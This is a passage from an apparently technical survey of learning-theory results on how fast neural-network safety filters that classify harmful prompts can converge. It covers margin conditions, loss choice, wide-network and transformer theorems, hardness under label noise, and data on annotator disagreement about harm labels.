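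### When η has few variables at each stage

Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, remove d from the exponent by assuming that η has a compositional structure. One can compute η(x) in q + 1 stages, each of which passes at most K numbers to the next. Every one of these numbers is either the maximum of some numbers from the stage before or a function of smoothness β that uses at most d\* of them. The best possible rate is then

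n^(−b(1+α)/((2+α)b+d\*)), where b = β × min(1, β)^q.

ReLU networks that minimise the hinge loss attain this rate up to a logarithmic factor. If β is at least 1, then b = β and the formula is the previous one with d\* in place of d. With d\* = 4 in the example above, the exponent rises to 2/7, and halving the bound requires about 11 times as much data.

Counting weights shows why d drops out. Approximating a smooth function of d variables to within ε takes roughly ε^(−d/β) weights, because the network has to describe the function separately on that many small cells. A function of d\* variables needs only ε^(−d\*/β). The number of such functions in the composition is fixed, so the whole network needs about ε^(−d\*/b) weights. (For β below 1, an error of ε in one stage can become ε^β in the next, which is why b replaces β.)

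As in the classical proof, an approximation of η to within ε misclassifies only where η is within ε of 1/2, so the approximation error is about ε^(1+α). The estimation error is about (ε^(−d\*/b)/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), where the number of weights, about ε^(−d\*/b), replaces V. The two errors are equal at ε = n^(−b/((2+α)b+d\*)), and raising this to the power 1 + α gives the rate.

The constant in front of the rate may still depend on the input dimension d, as well as on K and q. Zhang and colleagues prove that this constant exists but don't give its value. Their margin condition is slightly stronger than the usual one because it also limits the probability of inputs with η exactly equal to 1/2. They think a step in Audibert and Tsybakov's proof for inputs without a density floor needs clarification when some inputs have η equal to 1/2.

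Under a hard margin, the rate improves to (log n)/n. A network whose size doesn't grow with n attains this rate, because it only has to approximate η closely enough to predict the more likely label. No method can guarantee better than 1/(32n) over this class once n is large. The exponential rates of the classical theory relied on a lower bound on the density, which Zhang and colleagues do not assume.

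### Do harm judgments have this structure?

Zhang and colleagues motivate the assumption with natural science, where many phenomena build up from interactions between neighbours at a series of scales. Some labelling processes look somewhat similar. The judge model that labelled Alfano and colleagues' conversations works through a fixed graph of policy questions, and each answer may depend on only a few earlier ones. The probability of harm might, for example, be the largest of several scores, one per type of hazard, each depending smoothly on how dangerous the subject is, how specific the request is and what the user seems to intend.

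But the first stage starts from the raw input x, so the composition must compute "how dangerous the subject is" from tokens or activations, in smooth steps that each take only a few inputs. This is awkward for language because a phrase at the start of a conversation can change the meaning of a request at the end.

Adding stages can often lower d\*. Suppose that η depends on the average of 1,000 activations. Computing the average in one stage gives d\* = 1,000, while repeatedly averaging pairs takes ten stages with d\* = 2. This greatly improves the exponent, but the number of inputs still affects the bound through K and q, which influence the unknown constant. Extra stages also require much more data if they are not smooth. With four stages of smoothness β = 1/2, b is 1/16. For α = 1 and d\* = 4, halving the bound then takes about 12 billion times as much data, compared with 11 times when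 β = 1.

The averaging example also shows that a single function can have several sets of parameters. A developer can't determine from a dataset which sets are valid. If any η that satisfies the assumption were changed only inside a tiny region containing no training example, so that it varied abruptly there and depended on every coordinate, the training data would be exactly the same. They can measure how quickly error falls as n grows, but a good fit over the sample sizes tried doesn't establish β, d\* or q, and the bound depends on all three.

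### Hinge loss or cross-entropy?

Developers commonly train filters with cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss. Its ideal output is the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), which determines η exactly. But the verdict depends only on whether η is above or below 1/2. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network trained with cross-entropy uses data to learn more about η than the verdict requires. For example, the log-odds are 6.9 at η = 0.999 and 9.2 at η = 0.9999, so the network must learn to distinguish these inputs even though the verdict is the same.

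The margin condition generally doesn't help with estimating the log-odds, because it restricts η near 1/2, while the log-odds are steep where η is near 0 or 1. Without a margin assumption, Zhang and colleagues compare an exponent of b/(2b + d\*) for hinge loss with b/(2b + 2d\*) for cross-entropy. With b = 1 and d\* = 4, the exponents are 1/6 and 1/10.

However, this compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that cross-entropy does worse. The cross-entropy bound comes from proving a rate for the loss itself and then converting it into a rate for misclassification. Neither step can be improved in general, but the worst distribution for one may not be the worst for the other, so the combined bound may be looser than necessary. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on pairs of easily confused image classes, the two losses performed almost identically. Networks trained on 5,000 images per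 class distinguished cats from dogs with 87.6% accuracy using hinge loss and 87.9% using cross-entropy.

Kim and colleagues prove a fast rate for cross-entropy when η is close to 0 or 1 on most inputs, but their condition becomes stricter as n grows. A single distribution can satisfy it for every n only if η equals 0 or 1 on almost every input, which means the labels have no randomness.

### Rates faster than 1/n

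Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, obtain rates that can be faster than 1/n with the square loss (f − y)², whose ideal output is 2η − 1. To do so, they bound the probability that the output differs from this ideal by more than the gap, as in the classical proof for a hard margin, instead of bounding the average loss and converting it.

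This requires η to be extremely smooth. For networks with tanh or sigmoid units and the usual squared penalty on the weights, the exponent stays below β/(r²d(6d − 1)), where r > 1 measures how flat the average loss is around its minimum. Beating 1/n with ten input dimensions therefore requires η to have more than 590 derivatives. For ReLU networks, Tepakbong and colleagues need a different assumption, which they call "highly non-standard", about how well networks approximate η on the actual data distribution.

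These results don't contradict the 1/n limit under a hard margin, because that limit comes from a worst-case distribution that changes with n. The constants in Tepakbong and colleagues' bound, including r, depend on the distribution, and their proof gives no way to compute them from data.

They also prove an exponential rate if some network in the class represents η exactly. The rate of decay depends on how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its weights, and their bound on this sensitivity grows exponentially with depth. In two-dimensional simulations with trained networks, test error fell roughly as n^(−1.62) under a hard margin and n^(−0.77) under a weaker one. This is encouraging evidence about trained networks, but a filter's inputs have far more than two dimensions.

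### Two meanings of margin

Kim and colleagues call the margin condition a noise condition and keep the word "margin" for an assumption about distance. This geometric margin requires that, for small ε,

P(distance from X to the decision boundary ≤ ε) ≤ Cε^g.

The geometric margin limits how often inputs lie near the boundary, and its exponent g is large when few do. The margin condition instead limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely.

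Either condition can hold when the other fails or is weak. If a judge model always gives the same text the same label, η is 0 or 1 everywhere and the hard margin holds, even if a small rewording would push many requests across the boundary. Conversely, a wide gap might separate two groups of prompts whose labels are nearly random, with η = 0.51 in one group and 0.49 in the other. The prompts then lie far from the boundary, but it takes thousands of examples to tell which group has the higher η.

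When both conditions hold and the boundary has s derivatives, Kim and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−s(1+α)/((2+α)s+(1+α)(d−1)/g)), again up to logarithms. As g grows, the term with d shrinks, and the rate approaches n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) in any dimension. They suggest that images have a large geometric margin, because a blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph doesn't look like any real picture.

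García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, isolate the effect of distance by assuming labels without noise. The Bayes risk is then zero, so the excess risk equals the error rate. They construct a boundary from many small bumps, each either present or absent, and make inputs near it rare. If no sampled input falls in the region a bump affects, a learner can't tell from the sample whether the bump is there. The table compares the resulting limits with the rates proved for networks, omitting logarithmic factors.

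| Shape of the boundary | No method can guarantee a faster rate than | Rate proved for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded slope (Lipschitz) | n^(−g/(g+d−1)) | the same |
| Little high-frequency variation (Barron) | n^(−g/(g+2(d−1)/(d+1))) | n^(−g/(g+2)) |
| Convex, with bounded slope | n^(−g/(g+(d−1)/2)) | n^(−g/(g+d−1)), from the first row |

Perfectly consistent labels therefore don't guarantee fast learning. With ten dimensions and a boundary of bounded slope, evenly spread inputs give g = 1 and a rate of n^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data. With g = 81, the rate is n^(−0.9). The classical exponential rate is not subject to this limit because a smooth η with a hard margin implies an empty gap between harmful and harmless inputs.

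These worst-case limits constrain how fast the error falls with n far more than how large it is. In the ten-dimensional example with g = 1, the constant in front of n^(−1/10) is 2^(−64), so the theorem allows a tiny error at every realistic sample size.

### What the minimiser assumption leaves unproved

Kim and colleagues write that they "did not consider a computational issue". The hinge-loss proofs tolerate a small failure of optimisation. If the trained network's average training loss is within Δ of the minimum, the step that compares it with f₀ still works, and the bound grows by a small multiple of Δ. But preserving a rate as fast as (log n)/n requires a tiny Δ, because that rate is about 0.000014 with a million examples. The minimum is usually unknown, because a network's loss is not a convex function of its weights and training can stop at a point that only looks like the minimum.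 Keeping the best of 100 random starts, as Kramár and colleagues did, makes a poor result less likely but doesn't show how far the best run was from the minimum.

Many networks can reach the lowest loss, but Tepakbong and colleagues' theorems cover only those whose largest weight is as small as possible. The theorems also assume that this weight stays bounded however large the sample becomes. For a finite α, Zhang and colleagues' theorem restricts the search to sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't enforce sparsity.

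Hinge loss and square loss cannot be negative, so a network with a training loss of exactly zero must be a minimiser. Very large networks can often reach zero loss, but the estimation bounds used for hinge loss grow with the number of nonzero weights and become useless once the weights outnumber the examples. The Qwen Team's filters have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as training samples. A useful bound for networks of that size has to depend on something other than the number of weights, such as which of the many possible solutions gradient descent reaches.

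## What is proved for classifiers actually trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent is easiest to analyse when it trains only the last layer of a model. The earlier layers then turn each input x into a fixed list of numbers φ(x), its features or representation, and the classifier's output is a weighted sum of them, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. The usual losses are convex in the weights w, so training can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't a global one. Researchers can therefore bound the optimisation error instead of assuming it is zero. When training also changes the earlier layers, the loss is no longer convex, and most theorems rely on those layers staying close to where they started.

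### Exponential rates on a fixed representation

Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017), in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every example. The label y is 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and the loss is the square loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. After each new example (x, y), the algorithm replaces w with

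w − s[(f(x) − y)φ(x) + λw],

where s is the step size. It uses each example once, and the final classifier averages the weights from the second half of training. The list of features may be infinitely long, because the computation needs only the kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, a measure of how similar two inputs are.

They assume a hard margin: η(x) is always at least t₀ from 1/2, so the ideal output for the square loss, 2η(x) − 1, is at least 2t₀ from zero. They also assume that for some λ, the classifier g that minimises the penalised loss over the whole distribution has the right sign on almost every input, with an output at least t₀ from zero. Any trained classifier whose output is everywhere within less than t₀ of g's makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, so its excess risk is zero, although its outputs may be far from 2η(x) − 1.

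The probability that training misses this target falls exponentially with n, while the square loss falls only as a power of n. The rates differ because any error in the estimate of η adds to the square loss, but the predicted label changes only when the error is large enough to move the estimate across 1/2. For example, if we estimate η from repeated labels of a single input where η is 0.9, going from 20 labels to 40 halves the expected squared error but cuts the chance that at least half the labels are wrong from about 7 in a million to about 2 in ten billion.

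This argument also gives a stronger result than a bound on expected excess risk. With probability at least 1 − q, where q shrinks exponentially, the particular classifier produced by training is as good as the Bayes classifier.

Nitanda and Suzuki (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors*, extend the result to other losses, including the logistic loss that developers use for filters. If the features are scaled so that ‖φ(x)‖ is at most 1, their bound for the logistic loss after T examples is

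expected excess risk ≤ 2 exp(−m²λ²T / 4608), where m = log((1/2 + t₀)/(1/2 − t₀)).

The bound applies only once T passes a threshold, and averaging the weights lowers that threshold. Below the threshold, the ordinary slow rates hold.

The bound is hard to apply because the theorem guarantees only that a small enough λ exists, and how small depends on the unknown distribution. If labels are at least 90% consistent on every input, m is about 2.2. The bound then falls to 1% at about 500,000 examples for λ = 0.1, but at about 50 million for λ = 0.01. The threshold on T grows even faster as λ shrinks, roughly as 1/λ³.

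### A linear layer on a frozen language model

The simplest probes fit this theory closely. The developer freezes a language model, uses its activations as φ(x), and trains a single layer of weights on them. The theorems then apply directly, as long as the labelled examples play no part in choosing the representation and the developer trains as the theorems prescribe. (Kramár and colleagues made 1,000 passes over the same examples with AdamW, whereas these theorems need a fresh example at each step.)

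In *Exponential Convergence Rates of Classification Errors on Learning with SGD and Random Features*, Yashima, Nitanda and Suzuki (2019) prove a similar result for a linear layer on finitely many random features. Once there are enough features, the exponential rate doesn't depend on how many there are. The features approximate a kernel, which the theorem assumes suits the task. A language model's activations come from training on other text, so no comparable result guarantees that using more of them will eventually be enough.

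A developer needs an assumption about how activations relate to harm. Nitanda and Suzuki assume that the classifier can represent the function that minimises the expected loss. For a linear probe with logistic loss, this means that the log-odds of harm are exactly a weighted sum of the activations. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the best penalised fit classifies every input correctly, with its output at least some fixed distance from the decision threshold. A hard margin does not guarantee even this weaker condition.

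Suppose a probe takes one activation as input, this activation is much larger for long harmful prompts than for short ones, and labellers miss the harm in one in ten of the long harmful prompts. The last column shows the score from the linear classifier, with a constant term, that minimizes average logistic loss.

| Kind of prompt | Activation | Share of traffic | η | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
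| Harmless | −1 | 60% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Short harmful | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Long harmful | 20 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.97 |

A threshold at zero on the activation would reproduce the Bayes classifier and err on 2% of traffic. The logistic fit lets through all the short harmful prompts and errs on 22%. To score those prompts high, the line would have to rise so steeply that the long prompts would score very close to 1, and the mislabelled ones among them would then incur a very large loss. Because the loss is convex, gradient descent finds this fit, and more data only brings the trained classifier closer to it.

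Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues describe a setting where their condition holds. The two classes lie a positive distance apart, every label is wrong with the same probability, and the kernel is rich enough to represent any function with somewhat more than d/2 derivatives. The linear probe in the example doesn't meet the condition because the noise varies between inputs and a linear function can't fit that variation.

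### Very wide networks

A full neural network can also behave almost as if its features were fixed, provided its layers are wide enough. The output of a layer with many neurons is a sum of many small contributions, so a tiny coordinated change in each can alter the sum substantially. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move during training. The network then stays close to a linear approximation around its random starting weights W₀,

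f_W(x) ≈ f_W₀(x) + ⟨∂f_W₀(x), W − W₀⟩.

The derivatives ∂f_W₀(x) act as fixed features, and their inner products define the neural tangent kernel.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approximation for networks trained with the logistic loss. It assumes that some unit-length weighting of the network's features at the start of training classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least ζ. For a network with L layers and n training examples, the expected loss on new inputs, averaged over the steps of training, is at most of order L⁶/(nζ²), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for deep networks either fell only as 1/√n, or grew exponentially with depth and required smoother units than ReLU.

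A misclassified input has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so dividing the bound on the loss by log 2 (about 0.69) gives a bound on the misclassification rate, with no unknown Bayes risk to add. However, the assumption already restricts the Bayes risk. If ζ stays fixed as n grows, the loss tends to zero, which is possible only if each input determines its label.

The theorem also requires each layer to have at least of order n³L¹⁶d/ζ⁸ neurons. With a million training examples, n³ alone is 10¹⁸. The rate may also hold for much narrower networks. On a toy problem where the label depends on two of d coordinates, Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks with only 128 neurons and measured a test error of about 0.15d²/n, consistent with the theory.

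*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers noisy labels, for regression with the square loss. When the labels are 1 and −1, the function to estimate is 2η − 1. The paper proves that gradient descent on a deep ReLU network reaches an average squared error of order n^(−2r/(2r+c)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for kernel methods. Here r measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel is.

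Combining this with the margin condition gives a rate for classification, using Audibert and Tsybakov's conversion from squared error:

excess risk ≤ C n^(−2r(1+α)/((2r+c)(2+α))), up to logarithms.

For r = 1/2 and c = α = 1, the rate is n^(−1/3). So networks trained by gradient descent do have a proven rate that improves with α. In this case training takes only about √n steps, and stopping early keeps the network from fitting the noise. But the width must be at least of order n^7.5, or about 3 × 10²² neurons per layer for 1,000 examples. One reason is that the squared gap between the network and its linear approximation is bounded only by a multiple of m^(−1/3), where m is the width, so halving that bound takes eight times as many neurons.

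The approximation behind these proofs limits what they can explain, because under it the random starting weights determine the features and training can't develop new ones suited to recognising harm. Tepakbong and colleagues object that existing proofs of exponential rates under a hard margin cover shallow networks in this regime, which doesn't represent what deeper networks can express. The smoothness r is defined relative to the kernel, so it isn't the β of the classical theory. Li and colleagues leave to future work networks whose weights move far from their starting values and architectures that aren't fully connected.

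### A theorem for transformers

*On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2024) studies the classifiers closest to those that developers use. It bounds the misclassification rate of transformer encoders, which are networks that process a sequence of tokens by letting each token draw information from the others. The bound includes the error left by gradient descent. The paper uses the classical definition of smoothness and assumes that η has the same compositional structure as in Zhang and colleagues' work, with at most d\* inputs at each stage and β at least 1.

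The classifier runs M separate transformers on the same text and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + w_M f_M(x), with every w_k ≥ 0 and a total of at most 1.

The classifier labels the text harmful if f(x) is positive. Each transformer receives a fixed-length sequence with each token's position encoded alongside it, and alternates attention layers with small feedforward networks. An attention head compares a token with all the others and copies information from the single best match, whereas ordinary transformers blend information from many tokens. Each layer has about n^(d\*/(2β+d\*)) heads. A final small network converts one number from the last layer into the output f_k(x), which is clipped so that its absolute value is at most a constant times log n.

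Training starts with all the outer weights w_k at zero. The algorithm draws the weights inside the transformers at random from a wide interval, whose width grows as a power of n, and then sets most of them permanently to zero. Every step of gradient descent on the logistic loss ends with two projections:

- The outer weights move to the nearest point at which they are all non-negative and add up to at most 1.
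- If the inner weights, taken together, have moved more than a small fixed distance from their starting values, they return to the nearest point within that distance.

Training takes nM steps with a step size of 1/(nM), and the final classifier uses the weights from the step with the lowest training loss.

For large enough n, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times

(log n)³ n^(−min(β/(2(2β+d\*)), 1/6)).

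If nearly all labels are nearly certain, in a sense discussed below, this improves to

(log n)⁶ n^(−min(β/(2β+d\*), 1/3)).

Neither exponent depends on the length of the text or the number of values per token. For β = 1 and d\* = 4, the exponents are 1/12 and 1/6. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data at the slower rate and 64 times as much at the faster one. Zhang and colleagues' exponent for exact minimisers of the same loss is 1/10, which is close to the slower rate's 1/12. Neither rate depends on α, so an ordinary margin condition doesn't improve them.

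### How the proof controls three errors at once

Kohler and Krzyżak bound the excess logistic loss by the sum of an approximation, a generalisation and an optimisation term, plus a small remainder.

The approximation term concerns a set of "good" weights for a single transformer. The proof constructs weights for which the transformer's output is close to the log-odds of harm, and shows that all nearby weights do almost as well. The error is of order n^(−β/(2β+d\*)) + n^(−1/3), up to logarithms.

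The generalisation term measures how well the classifier could fit random labels. It does not grow with M, because the outer weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The combined output is therefore a weighted average of the transformers' outputs, possibly shrunk towards zero, and such an average can fit random labels no better than the best single transformer. The term depends on the size of one transformer and has the same order as the approximation error, so the proof works even with far more parameters than examples. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, since Kohler and Krzyżak cite their earlier result that over-parametrised networks which minimise the training loss can do badly on new data.

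To bound the optimisation term, suppose that N of the M transformers happen to start with good weights. Giving each of these an outer weight of 1/N, and the others zero, would produce a good classifier. The loss is convex in the outer weights, so gradient descent provably does about as well as this choice. The inner weights change during training, but the second projection limits their total movement, and averaging over N transformers reduces the effect of that movement. The number of steps has to be n × M so that the remaining error is of order M(log n)²/(nM), or (log n)²/n.

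The last step converts a bound on excess loss into a bound on excess misclassification risk. In general, the excess risk is at most the square root of half the excess loss, which halves the exponent in the convergence rate. When labels are nearly certain, a different inequality avoids the square root.

### Guessing a representation

The argument needs some transformers to start with good weights by pure luck. Kohler and Krzyżak show that each has a probability of at least e^(−(log n)²√n) of doing so. To make enough lucky starts likely, they require M to grow faster than

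e^((log n)³√n).

At n = 100, this is about 10^424. At n = 1,000,000, it has more than a million digits. Training has to take n times as many steps as there are transformers. The true requirement may be larger, because the √n in the exponent comes from the proof's estimate that at most a constant times √n weights have to land in the right place. That estimate appears too low when d\* is greater than 2β, since the prescribed number of attention heads already exceeds √n in that case.

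Kohler and Krzyżak compare a number of parameters that grows exponentially with √n to the "massive over-parametrization" of modern deep learning. The situation is different for the Qwen Team's filters, which have up to a few thousand times as many parameters as training samples.

The theorem also holds if gradient descent trains only the outer weights and leaves every transformer at its initial values. Kohler and Krzyżak therefore say that their "estimate is based on representation guessing and not representation learning." Mathematically, the result belongs with those for a linear layer on random features, since gradient descent selects useful transformers from an enormous random collection without improving them. Kohler and Krzyżak also mention a lower bound by Yehudai and Shamir, under which learning even a single ReLU unit from random features requires the number of units or the size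 of the weights to grow exponentially with the dimension. Kohler and Krzyżak consider the bound's practical relevance unclear, because networks similar to random features have achieved useful rates under other assumptions.

### What the faster rate assumes about labels

The faster rate requires that for every n,

P( max(η/(1 − η), (1 − η)/η) > n^(1/3) ) ≥ 1 − n^(−1/3),

where η stands for η(X). In words, the odds in favour of the likelier label must exceed n^(1/3) on all but a share n^(−1/3) of the traffic. With a million examples, η must be below about 0.01 or above about 0.99 on at least 99% of inputs.

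Like Kim and colleagues' condition for cross-entropy, this one becomes stricter as n grows. For a fixed distribution, let A_n be the set of inputs whose odds exceed n^(1/3). If the condition holds for every n, P(A_n) is at least 1 − n^(−1/3), so it tends to 1. The sets shrink as n increases, so the probability that an input belongs to all of them is the limit of P(A_n), which is 1. An input in every A_n has infinite odds, so its η is 0 or 1. The condition can therefore hold for every n only if almost every input has a certain label, which makes the Bayes risk zero.

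Kohler and Krzyżak describe the condition more mildly, as implying that η is close to 0 or 1 with high probability. That is accurate for any single n, and their proof of the bound at a given n uses the condition only at that n. But a rate describes how the error on one distribution changes as n grows, and the theorem gives a rate only for distributions without noise. The theorem also assumes that η is built from functions of bounded slope, so, as in the classical theory, an empty gap must separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

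For the coding assistant with three kinds of prompt, network scans have η = 0.6 and make up 4% of traffic, and the odds on the other prompts are 49 to 1. The condition holds only up to n = 15,625, where n^(−1/3) is exactly 4%, and fails for every larger n. But the theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" n, with no figure given.

### Noisy labels can make learning intractable

These theorems may require enormous networks partly because their proofs are crude, but results from computational complexity suggest that part of the difficulty is inherent, at least if the guarantees must hold for every distribution of inputs.

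Computer scientists study this question for halfspaces, the decision regions of linear classifiers. They call a hard margin Massart noise, where the probability of a wrong label varies between inputs but stays below some bound under one half. They call the margin condition Tsybakov noise. Without noise, linear programming learns halfspaces efficiently. With Massart noise, the exact empirical risk minimiser still does well, since Massart and Nédélec's bound on its excess risk falls almost as fast as 1/n, but that minimiser is hard to find.

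*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time method for learning halfspaces can reliably get its error below a constant fraction of the noise bound. If up to 10% of labels can be wrong at any given input, the error may stay at some fixed fraction of 10%, even when hardly any inputs are noisy and the best halfspace makes almost no errors. The proof assumes, as cryptographers widely believe, that the Learning with Errors problem (solving linear equations with small random errors) takes nearly exponential time.

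An earlier paper, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), needs no such assumption but covers fewer methods. It applies to algorithms that learn about the data only through approximate averages, much as gradient descent does when it averages over many examples. These algorithms face the same barrier unless they request a superpolynomial number of averages or need them to be extremely precise. If the noise bound is close to one half, their error can also stay close to one half, even though some halfspace makes almost no errors.

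These results apply to linear classifiers trained with any convex loss that can be minimised in polynomial time, including the logistic and hinge losses. They also apply to neural networks of polynomial size trained by gradient descent for polynomially many steps. The probe that let through every short harmful prompt is a small example of how convex losses can fail. A developer could fix that probe by trying every threshold, because it uses a single activation, but this search becomes infeasible with thousands of activations, and on some distributions no efficient method can replace it.

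The hard distributions do not contradict the exponential rates for a fixed representation, because those rates require further assumptions. Nitanda and Suzuki assume that the classifier can represent the log-odds of harm exactly, and Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues assume that the penalised fit has the right signs. The hard distributions violate both assumptions, even though they satisfy the hard margin and have a simple halfspace close to the best classifier.

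Any method that handled Tsybakov noise on all distributions would also handle Massart noise, so the same barrier applies. Assumptions about the inputs can remove it. *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) reported that the problem's data requirements were largely understood, but its computational requirements were wide open. Later that year, *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, for a broad family of input distributions. Such assumptions don't always help when the noise is worse. *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023) cites lower bounds for labels that an adversary may corrupt freely. In that setting, algorithms that rely on averages need about d^poly(1/ε) queries to come within ε of the best halfspace in d dimensions, even if the inputs are Gaussian.

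These results mean that a margin condition alone can't support a proof that efficient training reaches the minimax rate for exact minimisers. The proof must also assume something about the inputs or the representation, and a certifier would have to check that assumption too. The results don't show that a given safety filter has learned badly, because the hard distributions are artificial and real text may be much easier to learn from.

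### Training that changes the representation

Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, analyses training in which the inner layers do change, and proves a nearly optimal rate for deep networks in which gradient descent learns all the weights. The result is for regression with a smooth target. One could apply it to 0–1 labels and threshold the estimate of η, but converting the squared-error bound into a classification bound would reduce the exponent of the rate, as it does for wide networks.

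*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) tracks how attention weights change during training. The data come from a "teacher" model of a known form, which the transformer learns to imitate. In one part of the analysis, an attention weight starts between 1/D and 2/D and converges to 1/K, where K is smaller than D. The remaining gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of further steps. Here gradient descent finds structure rather than selecting from random guesses. But the guarantee depends on the teacher having the assumed form, and nobody knows whether a process that labels text as harmful has that form.

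Developers who build filters from whole language models, as the Qwen Team did, start with pretrained weights and adjust them on labelled examples. None of the theorems above covers this kind of training. Li and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Kohler and Krzyżak analyse networks trained from random weights, and the results for a frozen representation apply only if fine-tuning leaves the pretrained layers unchanged.

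The exponential rates would apply to a linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights, instead of random ones, if the best fit of that linear model had the right signs. The model's fixed features would be the network's derivatives at the pretrained weights. Extending the rates to the fine-tuned network would also require a proof that it stays close to the linear model throughout fine-tuning. The existing proofs of this for wide networks rely on properties of random Gaussian weights, which pretraining doesn't preserve.

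## Do judgments of harm satisfy the margin condition, and can anyone check?

The fast rates all require that few inputs have η near 1/2, and most also require η to be smooth. Both conditions describe how people or models label text, so whether they hold depends on why the same text can get different labels.

### What makes harm labels random

Suppose a developer sends each prompt to one labeller picked at random from a pool. Then η(x) is the probability that this labeller marks x harmful. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because labellers disagree about harm, the written policy leaves a case open, or some labellers make mistakes. A learner faces the same difficulty whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. Better training for labellers reduces mistakes and a clearer policy settles open cases, though neither makes people share the same values.

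Raters' slips don't explain all of their disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement among the raters persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

The developer also influences η by choosing how to combine votes. If each label is the majority verdict of five raters, a prompt that 60% of the pool considers harmful gets the label "harmful" 68% of the time. Majority voting therefore moves η away from 1/2. Near 1/2, it multiplies the distance by about 1.9, which lowers the constant C₀ but leaves the margin exponent α unchanged.

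### How often raters disagree

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked an unusually large number of people, 123 in the US, to judge each of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After they removed 19 unreliable raters, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of the safety questions, so a stricter or looser rule would have given a different η.

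The crowd's majority verdict also differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd did not. A filter that learned the expert's labels perfectly would have an error rate of about a third when measured against the crowd's verdicts.

Other datasets report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. *DisaBench* (2026), on harms to disabled people, found an average kappa of 0.31 for whether a response was harmful. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a model and human annotators reached 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on deliberately ambiguous prompts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators of the hate-speech dataset HateXplain disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones.

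Several of these datasets deliberately over-represent hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) selected prompts to which a classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on these prompts, and their labels matched the original dataset's on only 72% of them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts, 64% of which came from the middle three of eleven harm levels. These figures show that borderline content exists, but they can't be used to estimate its share of a filter's traffic.

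Agreement can be much higher. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two humans and a language model all gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 prompt-response pairs (90.29%).

### Borderline traffic and the margin condition

Most ordinary traffic is probably plainly harmless, and some of the rest is probably plainly harmful. The margin condition can hold even when a good deal of content is borderline. Suppose that 10% of prompts have values of η spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rest lie outside that range. For small t, the share of traffic within t of 1/2 is then 0.5t, so α = 1 and C₀ = 0.5. If every prompt were borderline in this way, α would still be 1, but C₀ would be 5. Borderline traffic by itself therefore makes the bound larger but doesn't slow the rate.

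The rate gets slower if values of η are concentrated near 1/2. This could happen if a policy doesn't cover some common kind of request and labellers more or less guess. Attackers may also push traffic towards the boundary, because they have a reason to reword a harmful request until it looks acceptable. Of the uncertain prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, 70.1% were marked "adversarial" in the original dataset. Filters exist largely to handle adversarial requests, so an assumption that holds only for ordinary questions is of limited use.

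### One policy, one labeller

A developer can remove the randomness by having one model label everything, as long as it always gives the same text the same label. The hard margin then holds and the Bayes risk is zero. After the comparison on 1,050 pairs, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* used its model alone to label all 42,000 pairs in its corpus.

The disagreement is then about where the boundary lies. On the 1,050 pairs, the model marked 163 as harmful, one human 161 and the other human 103. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as labellers of BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Any two gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples, even when both came from the same family. A filter that matches one model's labels exactly could therefore have an error of 10–20% when measured against another's.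 The boundary may also be intricate, and García and Petersen's lower bounds show that noise-free labels don't guarantee fast learning.

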